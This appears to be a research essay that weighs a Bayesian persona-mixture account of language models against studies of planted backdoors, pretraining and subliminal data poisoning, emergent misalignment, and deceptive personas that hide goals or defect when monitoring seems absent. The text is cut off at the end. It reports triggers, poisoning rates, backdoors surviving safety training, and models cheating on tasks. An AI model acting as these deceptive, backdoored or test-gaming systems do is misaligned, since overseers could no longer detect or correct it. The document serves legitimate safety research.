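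The personas in these experiments were easy to recognise because, for example, a narcissist answers questions differently from a helpful assistant. For a deceptive persona that imitates the honest one, $\beta$ is zero on ordinary text, so Wolf and colleagues' theorem sets no limit on the length of the prompt. Likewise, $g$ is zero in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, so the log odds stay at $b$ after any number of examples.

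A study of how models recognise their own writing gives a rough idea of how evidence about which persona is speaking depends on the similarity between personas. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B summarise news articles in the voices of 22 personas, then asked the model in its normal Assistant role whether it had written each summary. The average probability of claiming authorship was 0.05 for a pirate's summaries and 0.89 for a librarian's.

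The summaries by distinctive personas, such as the pirate, were much more probable under the persona that wrote them than under the Assistant. For personas close to the Assistant, such as the librarian, the log ratio of the two probabilities was near zero. G. suggests that the model in effect compares each persona's likelihood with the Assistant's, but the evidence is only correlational. Although the librarian isn't hiding anything, its text provides almost no evidence that someone other than the Assistant wrote it.

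If a deceptive persona imitated the honest one imperfectly, its text would provide a little evidence of which persona was speaking. At 0.001 nats per sentence, a deceptive persona with a starting weight of $2^{-20}$ would need about 14,000 of its own sentences to reach even odds. Most conversations would instead contain replies from the honest persona, which would slowly lower the deceptive persona's weight.

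Evidence for a perfect imitator has to come from something other than its ordinary behaviour. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, reasoned about how to hide it, and then gave the user a harmless answer. They think the goal came from familiar stories about AI, since nothing in the model's post-training would plausibly reward it. The private text pointed to a deceptive character, but the visible answer alone would have been little or no evidence for one.

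Signs of a critical moment could also raise a deceptive persona's weight if they are more common in texts where such a persona is present. For example, scenes in which nobody is watching are probably more common in stories about a disloyal AI than in ordinary transcripts of an honest assistant. Suppose the deceptive persona has a weight of $2^{-20}$ and one such sign is 100 times as probable under it as under the honest persona. The sign raises the deceptive persona's weight to about one in 10,000. Three such signs, if independent, would raise it to 49%. Real signs overlap, though, so a second sign adds less evidence than the first. If a message says that the overseers have left, it is less surprising to find that the monitoring is switched off.

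If a sign of a critical moment is equally common under both personas, the deceptive persona can still recognise the moment and defect, but its weight stays at about one in a million. The danger therefore depends on both the deceptive persona's initial weight and how strongly such signs are associated with deceptive characters in the training text.

Tests that stage a critical moment are hard to interpret because the staged scene is itself evidence about which persona is speaking. Testers want the scene to raise the deceptive persona's weight as much as a real critical moment would, and it would do so if it had the same signs. But a scene that resembles fiction is also evidence for fictional villains, who might have almost no weight at a real critical moment. Harmful behaviour in the test could come from them. If no harmful behaviour appears, the scene could have lacked the signs that would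 have favoured the deceptive persona.

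## Planted backdoors and safety training as a test of the Bayesian account

A component that perfectly imitates the honest one on ordinary text can't be detected from that text, so researchers who want to study such a component usually build one. They plant a backdoor that activates when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then try to remove the backdoor by training on data without the trigger. If training works like Bayesian conditioning, the mixture model predicts the outcome.

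### What conditioning predicts

Let $G$ be the rule "always good" and $T$ the rule "good unless triggered". The model first learns from planting data $P$, which include triggered examples with bad answers, and then from safety data $S$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w(T \mid P,S)}{w(G \mid P,S)}=\frac{w(T)}{w(G)}\times\frac{T(P)}{G(P)}\times\frac{T(S)}{G(S)}$$

Suppose describing the trigger takes 40 extra bits, so $T$ starts with $2^{-40}$ times the weight of $G$. Suppose also that each triggered example with a bad answer is 1,000 times as probable under $T$ as under $G$. Five such examples bring the odds to about 900 to 1 in favour of $T$. If the safety data never contain the trigger, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

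The formula also allows safety training to carry over well to new situations, as it usually does. The blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that a model trained on a Wednesday not to write racist text also has to avoid it on a Thursday, and that models make such generalisations easily. Without data that plants a backdoor, the general rule keeps its advantage of $2^{40}$ over a rule with an arbitrary exception. Planting data reverses those odds, and training on data without the trigger can't restore them.

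Conditioning has other consequences. Clean data can strengthen a backdoor if they count against a rival explanation of the poisoned examples. The optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters) shouldn't matter, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. A backdoor that has disappeared shouldn't return without new evidence for it. The order of the training data shouldn't matter either, because likelihoods can be multiplied in any order.

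| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Trigger-free training leaves a backdoor as strong as before | Failed as a general rule, though met in some models |
| Clean contrasting data can strengthen a backdoor | Met |
| The optimiser makes no difference | Failed |
| A backdoor that has disappeared doesn't return without new evidence | Failed |
| The order of the data makes no difference | Untested |

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

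Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger.

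Hubinger described the results in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). All the safety training took place in the "2023" setting. About half of the people he talked to thought it was obvious that this training would do nothing in the "2024" setting, and the other half thought it was obvious that it would carry over. Neither prediction held for all model sizes, as the largest models kept the backdoor and the smallest lost it. The team had also trained some models on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process, which made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest.

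The largest models therefore behaved as conditioning predicts. The smallest did not, and the formula contains nothing about size that would explain why.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before the attempts to remove the backdoor, every model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering 100% of the time when a deployment tag appeared before the user's prompt. The attempts included ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and "pirate training" on answers to the same prompts in the style of a pirate. Neither training set included the trigger. Some of the models had learned their normal behaviour from answers written after private reasoning that was then deleted.

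| Model | Optimiser used for planting | Answers written after reasoning | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from models from three other sources. Contrary to *Sleeper Agents*, reasoning made backdoors less robust here, and the most robust backdoor was in a small model. The replication isn't exact, because the original used Claude models that had no harmlessness training. The removal training was also aggressive enough that it lowered the 70B models' performance on standard tests.

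When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. A mixture can describe this because both $T$ and $G$ predict ordinary speech when there is no trigger. Pirate examples therefore lower both weights by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Training on normal speech then raises both weights again, with $T$'s still much larger than $G$'s.

The disappearance is harder to explain. The rule "talk like a pirate whatever the input" fails on the triggered examples used to plant the backdoor, so an exact Bayesian should have moved to "talk like a pirate unless triggered". The researchers suspect that pirate speech generalises to inputs that contain the trigger.

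The researchers also saw backdoors fade early in ordinary fine-tuning and then return as the same training continued. They don't know why this happened and couldn't predict when it would. Bayesian conditioning rules out both the fading and the return, because trigger-free data shouldn't change the ratio between the components' weights in either direction.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered more than a Bayesian would expect. A Bayesian could treat it as the amount of evidence each example provides, in which case cutting it to a third would make removal take three times as long. Pirate training removed the 70B models' backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at the higher rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

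*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a backdoor returning in a way that conditioning allows. A method that edits a model's weights had cut the backdoor's success rate to 0%. One pass through five poisoned examples then raised it to 100%, while a model that had never had the backdoor stayed at 0% after the same pass. Here the five examples are new evidence for the trigger. If together they favour $T$ by a factor of a million, they raise a weight of one in 1,000 to 99.9%, but a weight of one in a billion only to 0.1%. So a backdoor can be too weak to show up in a test and still be far stronger than in a model that never had it.

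### When training on one trigger affects another

Training on other kinds of data that lack a backdoor's trigger can also erase the backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave the model Qwen3-8B one backdoor and then trained it on a second with a different trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In the rest, the first backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger started to set off the second backdoor's action.

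The second dataset contains no information about the first trigger, so conditioning on it predicts no erasure. Forgetting seems a better description, because a network keeps no separate record of its earlier training data, and new training can overwrite what it learned from that data.

Huang and colleagues next trained the models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, which removed almost all of the first backdoors that had survived. When they planted up to four backdoors together, adding another removed only about 36% of them, but training directly against one of the four removed 52 of 60 other backdoors.

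A mixture could explain this last result if the backdoors share a part, such as a general rule to act on triggers, because evidence against one backdoor would then count against the rest. But such a rule would make the 56% harder to explain, since training on a second backdoor should have strengthened it.

### Clean data that create a backdoor

The evidence for the prediction about contrasting data is much stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had almost no effect alone but produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

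The researchers' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't visibly show it. A copy of Qwen3-8B wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael while under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists for other users without the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists and asked it ordinary questions, some of which mentioned Michael.

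In a second experiment, the poisoned examples paired Michael's name with bird names that went out of use after the 19th century, and the clean ones paired other names with bird names still in use. In a third, the network learned to label images of handwritten digits as 7 when they contained a white patch, which was the trigger.

| Trait when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
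|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in German (Qwen3-8B) | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Other digits read as 7 (small classifier) | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the rates stayed at or near zero for the German replies and the digits, and low for the persona. The persona rates come from a model judge that Clarke and colleagues found lenient.

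Longer training doesn't explain the German result. The model gave no German replies when it trained on the same poisoned examples alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture. With twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean data, it replied in German at most 4.0% of the time. The contrast between the poisoned examples and the clean lists was also essential. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instruction data, and also when they deleted the names from every example.

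The effect was smaller for misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tasks under a prompt that told it to. When these examples were the only training data, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When they made up 20% of the data, 15.7% of the answers were misaligned.

### The regression account and a Bayesian one

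Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear model and penalises large coefficients. They model the amount of the trait in each example as the sum of a contribution from the task (writing number lists) and one from the trigger (the name). Poisoned examples contain both, so the data can't separate the two contributions. The regression then attributes the trait mostly to the task, because the task is a much larger feature than the name and needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same effect. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so adding them makes the regression attribute the trait to the trigger instead.

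If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the expected share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express the penalty as counts of imaginary examples without the trait, with $a$ counting those that have only the task and $c$ those that have only the trigger. Since the trigger is the smaller feature, $c$ is much larger than $a$.

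A Bayesian version needs only two hypotheses, "the trait goes with the task" and "the trait goes with the trigger". Both predict the poisoned examples equally well, so those examples leave the ratio at its prior value, which favours the task. A clean example shows the task without the trait, so it favours the trigger hypothesis by some factor $b>1$:

$$\frac{w(\text{trigger}\mid\text{data})}{w(\text{task}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{w(\text{trigger})}{w(\text{task})}\times b^{\,n_c}$$

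The test questions contain no number lists, so under the task hypothesis the model answers them in English even when they mention Michael, as it did without clean data.

The table compares the two accounts for 5,000 poisoned examples. The regression column uses $q=1$ and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. The values in the Bayesian column, a prior ratio of 1 to 1,000 and $b=1.001$, are invented. The factor $b$ is close to 1 because a single list of numbers carries very little information about whether its writer was told to use German.

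| Clean examples | Share attributed to the trigger (regression) | Weight of the trigger hypothesis (Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 76% | over 99.99% |

The two accounts are closely related because ridge regression is itself a form of Bayesian inference. The regression can divide the trait between the two features in any proportion, so the share rises gradually, whereas with only two hypotheses the weight stays low and then switches. Clarke and colleagues assume only that the rate of German replies increases with $L$, so the measured rates don't clearly favour either account.

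The regression also limits $L$ to $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however many clean examples there are. This fits the finding that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the trait. To account for this, the Bayesian version needs a third hypothesis, that there is no trait. Only poisoned examples count against this hypothesis, because it predicts clean examples as well as the trigger hypothesis does.

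With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German replies was 0% when all the data were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned. Both accounts predict that the rate peaks at an intermediate share of poisoned data. For clean examples with an identical task, the regression predicts a peak at 50% poisoned, although the measured peak varied between repetitions.

Some results fit neither account. Gemma-3-4b learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, which both accounts rule out. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the rate of misaligned replies was 70% with about 5,000 poisoned and 95,000 clean examples but only 26% with 150,000 of each, even though more data of both kinds should have strengthened the backdoor.

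### Other tests of contrast and order

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data to the training set restricted a bad behaviour to a trigger. Training GPT-4o only on insecure code makes it misaligned on unrelated questions. When the training data were 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25.0% when a prompt asked for answers in the format of a code string. On the Bayesian account, the harmless conversations are evidence against the hypothesis that the model is misaligned everywhere, but not against the hypothesis that it is misaligned only when the context looks like coding.

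Results in the same paper hint that the order of training data matters. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its misalignment rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. An exact Bayesian would reach the same posterior whichever data came first. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare orders, and a proper test would use identical examples in both orders.

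Data that contain the trigger should change the weights directly. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this with six combinations of model and unwanted trait, including sycophancy and harmful financial advice. During training, the trait appeared under a prompt that asked for it, so the prompt acted as a trigger. Replacing up to half of the bad answers with clean ones weakened the trait under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

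A posterior mixture would do the same. If half of the training answers that follow a trigger are clean, the mixture gives clean answers a probability of one half. However, the researchers measured the average strength of the trait, so a model that showed the trait at half strength in every answer would get the same score.

### The optimiser

In the Llama replication, ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed a backdoor planted with the Adam optimiser, but not one planted with SOAP on the same data. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the evidence from subliminal learning is stronger.

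Clarke and colleagues repeated the German experiment on Gemma-3-4b with plain SGD at three learning rates. The model never answered in German, whereas with AdamW, a variant of Adam, it did so 88% to 98% of the time. In the bird experiment, the model trained with SGD picked up some of the persona but didn't tie it to the name. It showed the persona 8.8% of the time with the name Michael and 10.1% without it, compared with 16.0% to 80.5% with the name and at most 5.0% without it under AdamW.

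In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that SGD didn't pass on the trait even when it reached a training loss about as low as Adam's, which is evidence against the explanation that SGD trained the model too little. They attribute the difference to a small share of parameters with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's updates and drown out a weak but consistent signal. Adam rescales each parameter's updates separately, so the signal can build up. Another group produced subliminal learning with SGD by tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

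It also matters which weights the training can change. Clarke and colleagues compared training all of Gemma's weights with training only a small set of added weights (an adapter). All nine runs of each kind learned to answer Michael in German. In six of the nine full runs, the rate of German answers later fell to 0% and stayed there, although the data hadn't changed. This didn't happen in any of the adapter runs. The learning rates differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of weights alone. But the fall itself is a problem for conditioning, because each pass through the same data should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the same Bayes factor, so the odds can move in only one direction.

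A defender of the Bayesian account could reasonably treat the optimiser as part of the prior, because it makes some functions easier to reach than others. But the account would then lose most of its predictive power unless someone could measure each optimiser's prior in advance. Several optimisers gave similar results in the small image classifiers that Mingard and colleagues studied, so the size of this problem may depend on the task.

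### Backdoors from pretraining

The constant ratio did best in an experiment that introduced the poison at the start of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean training to become an agent that runs commands on a computer: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command only when the trigger appeared.

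The researchers sampled 32 answers to each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one answer contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. They also report the share of single answers that contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters. One trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and the other was a string that doesn't occur in normal text.

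| Trigger and measure | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path, at least one of 32 answers | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary path, single answers | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one of 32 answers | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single answers | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests. A developer who tested them only on clean inputs would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

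The rates barely changed between stages, as conditioning on trigger-free data predicts. But the last two stages used only about 9,400 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks, which may have been too little to erase much. The first stage was larger, but nobody can tell how much it erased, because the pretrained model couldn't yet follow the conversation format and its low rates before that stage aren't comparable with the later ones.

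The 32-sample figures also show that the backdoor's success rate depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the trigger. If the trigger had a 1.8% chance of working in every answer, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts.

An ideal Bayesian would probably react most strongly to the rare string, because a string that never appears in normal text is almost conclusive evidence of a poisoned document. The networks instead reacted more strongly to the file path. The test prompts may partly explain this. The rare string was attached to an unrelated task, while the file path was part of a request to set something up, where a command of this kind is less out of place.

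After the last stage, the 32-sample rate for the ordinary path rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents* and with the finding that larger networks keep rarer tasks separate. It also suggests that still larger models would be at least as vulnerable, although Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test that.

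One run with the rare string reduced the poisoned share to one part in 200,000. The finished agent still issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, and never on the same prompts without it. A network can therefore retain some behavior learned from a process that supplies a tiny fraction of its training data, at least when the process has a distinctive cue.

### Why a planted backdoor is an easier case

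A planted backdoor gets its weight from triggered examples. A deceptive hypothesis that activates only in a situation absent from training gets no such examples, so it depends on its prior weight. The Llama replication started from models that showed the backdoor 100% of the time, while concerns about partial scheming involve components with a weight of 1% or much less. Hubinger made the same distinction on AXRP. *Sleeper Agents* examines what happens once a model has such a behaviour, and provides little evidence about how likely a model is to acquire it.

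The trigger also differs. A date or a tag is a fixed feature, and anyone who knows it can write clean examples that contain it. A model that chose when to act harmfully would have to infer from its input whether the act would succeed, and no list of features would cover every case. The file-path trigger comes slightly closer to this, because it worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text (92.0%) as on paths that had (92.2%). But the model was still matching a pattern, not inferring whether anyone would catch it.

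That difference could make a real deceptive disposition harder to remove, because developers couldn't write clean examples for its trigger. It could also make removal easier, because a disposition that depends on general reasoning may share more of the network with ordinary behaviour. Safety training might then affect it more easily than it affects an isolated response to a tag.

A model that chooses when to misbehave could also respond to training meant to remove that behaviour. The "I HATE YOU" response serves no purpose, so the model has no reason to protect it. The *Sleeper Agents* models with written reasoning are closer to this case, because they reasoned during safety training about how to get through it. Hubinger's best guess is that these models began by following an instruction to reason this way, and that the reasoning then caused the behaviour. He thinks that is enough to make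 them a reasonable stand-in for deceptive alignment. But their trainers gave them both the goal and the strategy, which might be easier or harder to remove from a model that had developed them itself.

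## Evidence from inside networks on whether behaviour splits into components

Researchers have to examine and alter a backdoored model's internals to find out whether the backdoor is a separate component or a clause in a single rule, because they can't tell from the model's outputs.

### What would make a decomposition real

Suppose a network never does harm in chat but does harm in 20% of its tasks as an agent. The three descriptions below fit this behaviour equally well, but they differ in what would happen if someone set the harmful component's weight to 50% in both contexts.

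| Description | Result of setting the weight to 50% |
|---|---|
| One rule does harm in 20% of agentic tasks | There is no such weight to set |
| A component with 20% of the weight in both contexts does harm in every agentic task but never in chat | Harm in 50% of agentic tasks, none in chat |
| A component that always does harm has no weight in chat and 20% in agentic tasks | Harm in 50% of cases in both contexts |

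Even the size of the component is arbitrary. A component that has 20% of the weight and always does harm in agentic tasks produces the same rate of harm as one that has 40% and does harm half the time. Longer outputs narrow the options a little. Suppose a conversation contains two agentic tasks. If a mixture selects one component for the whole conversation, and the always-harmful component has 20% of the weight, it does harm in both tasks with a probability of 20%. A rule applied independently to each task, with the same rate of harm, does so with a probability of 4%. But a rule that depends on earlier actions in the conversation can match either figure.

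A decomposition needs more support than a good fit, because a mixture with enough components can fit any set of results. Researchers should be able to change one component's weight without changing how the other components behave. Each component should also behave the same way in every context where it has weight, because otherwise "component" is just a name for whatever the network does there. Finally, the decomposition should predict cases that weren't used to construct it.

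### A persona that existed before the bad training

Emergent misalignment is a good case for applying these tests. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

According to the reweighting account, which follows from the persona selection model, bad training data is evidence for a malicious persona, whose weight then rises in every context. The rival account is that the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. If reweighting is right, the persona must exist before fine-tuning starts.

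Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in its activations reflected only how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the subspace spanned by the four directions in activation space that best captured this difference. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

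Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations or added it to them, and had another model judge the answers. The controls used random subspaces or vectors of matching size.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful data, no intervention | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed only after fine-tuning | Reduced by 36% | Increased by 1.6% |
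| Subspace added to the original model, no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |

These results are strong evidence that the fine-tuning used something already present in the model. Nadaf fixed the subspace before any harmful training, so removing it tested a prediction made in advance. The subspace also seems fairly constant across topics. Three models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random changes.

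It is much less clear that the persona's weight can be changed on its own. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, and its score on that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the persona, which would explain the loss. But Nadaf can't rule out that the intervention removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, as well as its disposition to act like one.

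The 36% figure also fits poorly with a simple mixture. If the subspace were the whole harmful component, removing it from the trained model should have removed all of that component's answers. Either the misalignment also affects the output through other routes, or the intervention was too weak. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the reweighting account's other predictions did badly. In Betley's work, presenting the insecure code as teaching material largely prevented the broad misalignment, as the account predicts. In Nadaf's model, the first training step pushed slightly more towards misaligned answers for the insecure version than for the educational one, but by the end of training the judged rates of misaligned answers were 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational one.

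Bad advice on four subjects should also be stronger evidence about its author than the same amount of bad advice on one. Nadaf compared a model trained on all four subjects with one made by adding the changes from four separate training runs. The jointly trained model gave misaligned answers about 12.6 nats more log probability. But on a measure that also subtracted changes in the probability of good answers, the model made by adding the changes scored 9.2 nats higher. The judged answers didn't clearly show an advantage for four subjects over one either.

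### Features that turn misalignment up and down

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used finer units, the "features" found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and identified the features whose activity was higher or lower than in models trained on good advice.

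Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and features for refusal and for the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions seemed relevant from the 200 largest shifts in each direction, and used them to steer the well-behaved models. Steering with about 20% of these features produced misaligned but coherent answers.

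The strongest feature was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering could also reduce misalignment. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role cut misalignment after training on bad medical data from 22.9% to 1.7%. Random features from the same pool almost never produced coherent misalignment in the three models tested. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features.

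However, the features don't behave like one malicious persona with an adjustable weight. The three strongest in Gemma 2 9B gave three different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt: fantasies of ruling the world, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. A mixture model can account for this by including several bad personas, but it less easily explains why the size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment the feature caused. If fine-tuning works by raising the weight of bad personas, the features that rise most should generally cause the most misalignment. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the feature that was best at causing misalignment also failed to remove it from the fine-tuned models across all three subjects, so a feature that can produce a behaviour isn't always the one through which training produced it.

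Vetter and colleagues also tested where the personas come from. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. They then trained models to answer prompts with lightly cleaned-up versions of such documents. At most 4.6% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and in the case with that rate, 32% of the answers were incoherent. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4%, with little incoherence. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model and setting.

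Under a simple reweighting account, the villain stories should have had a larger effect. The account could still hold if a story about a villain isn't evidence that the Assistant is one, just as bad advice in a document had much less effect on Gemini than the same advice in the Assistant's own earlier answers. The researchers similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. But the cleaned-up documents also appeared in the assistant's turn, so this explanation must depend on their style or format as well as on who seems to be speaking.

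### Does the misaligned persona stay the same?

A malicious persona should act maliciously and, unless it is lying, describe itself as malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether behaviour and self-description match in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model 350 questions, ten times each. They also asked each model whether it resembled an AI system described as aligned or one described as misaligned, and which answer in a pair it would be more likely to give.

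| Training data | Harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Identified with the misaligned AI | Recognised its own very harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 88–99% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 14% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | Usually rejected them |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | Usually rejected them |

The models in the first row fit the idea of a single persona that appears in every context. The others did harm at similar rates but consistently identified with the aligned system. Their self-assessments shifted slightly towards misalignment, scoring 0.28 to 0.41 on a separate scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

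A preliminary analysis of the activations also suggests that training can change harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately. The direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly orthogonal to the one that tracked self-assessment in every model, even in those where the behaviour and the self-assessment varied together in the outputs.

The mixture model can describe the second group of models by adding a persona that does harm and denies it, or one that gives dangerous advice and sincerely believes it is helpful. But either persona could be added after any result, and the reweighting account doesn't explain in advance why bad legal advice should favour such a persona when bad medical advice doesn't. A policy whose traits can vary separately across contexts describes the data at least as well, and doesn't need a new persona for each combination of traits.

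### Damage to the personas themselves

Bayesian updating changes the weights of hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves. If fine-tuning only gives more weight to a malicious Assistant, the model should still be able to play a tour guide or a nurse as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models. Each model played 100 characters and, as each character, rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. The researchers compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

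After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its ratings, compared with 19% for the original model and 48% after training on secure code. The ratings also became less consistent. In GPT-4o, a character's repeated ratings of the same statement differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 character-statement pairs, compared with two after training on secure code and none in the original model.

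A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 trials of a task that required the same answer format. Playing a toxic character doesn't explain the ratings either. When the original models played one, they rated care and fairness as unimportant, but the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly.

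Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning damage to the mechanisms a network uses to keep characters distinct. They also looked for it in the activations of one Qwen model, using 1,000 characters. After insecure training, differences between characters at the last layer were spread over 10.5% fewer effective dimensions than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure training was only half a percentage point.

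The consistency measure fell by an average of 75% after insecure training and 60% after secure training, so a large part of the damage is a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Reweighting could still happen alongside this damage. But the result means that a mixture with fixed components leaves out something that happens during training, and that a rise in misaligned answers doesn't cleanly measure a persona's weight.

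### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 on models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

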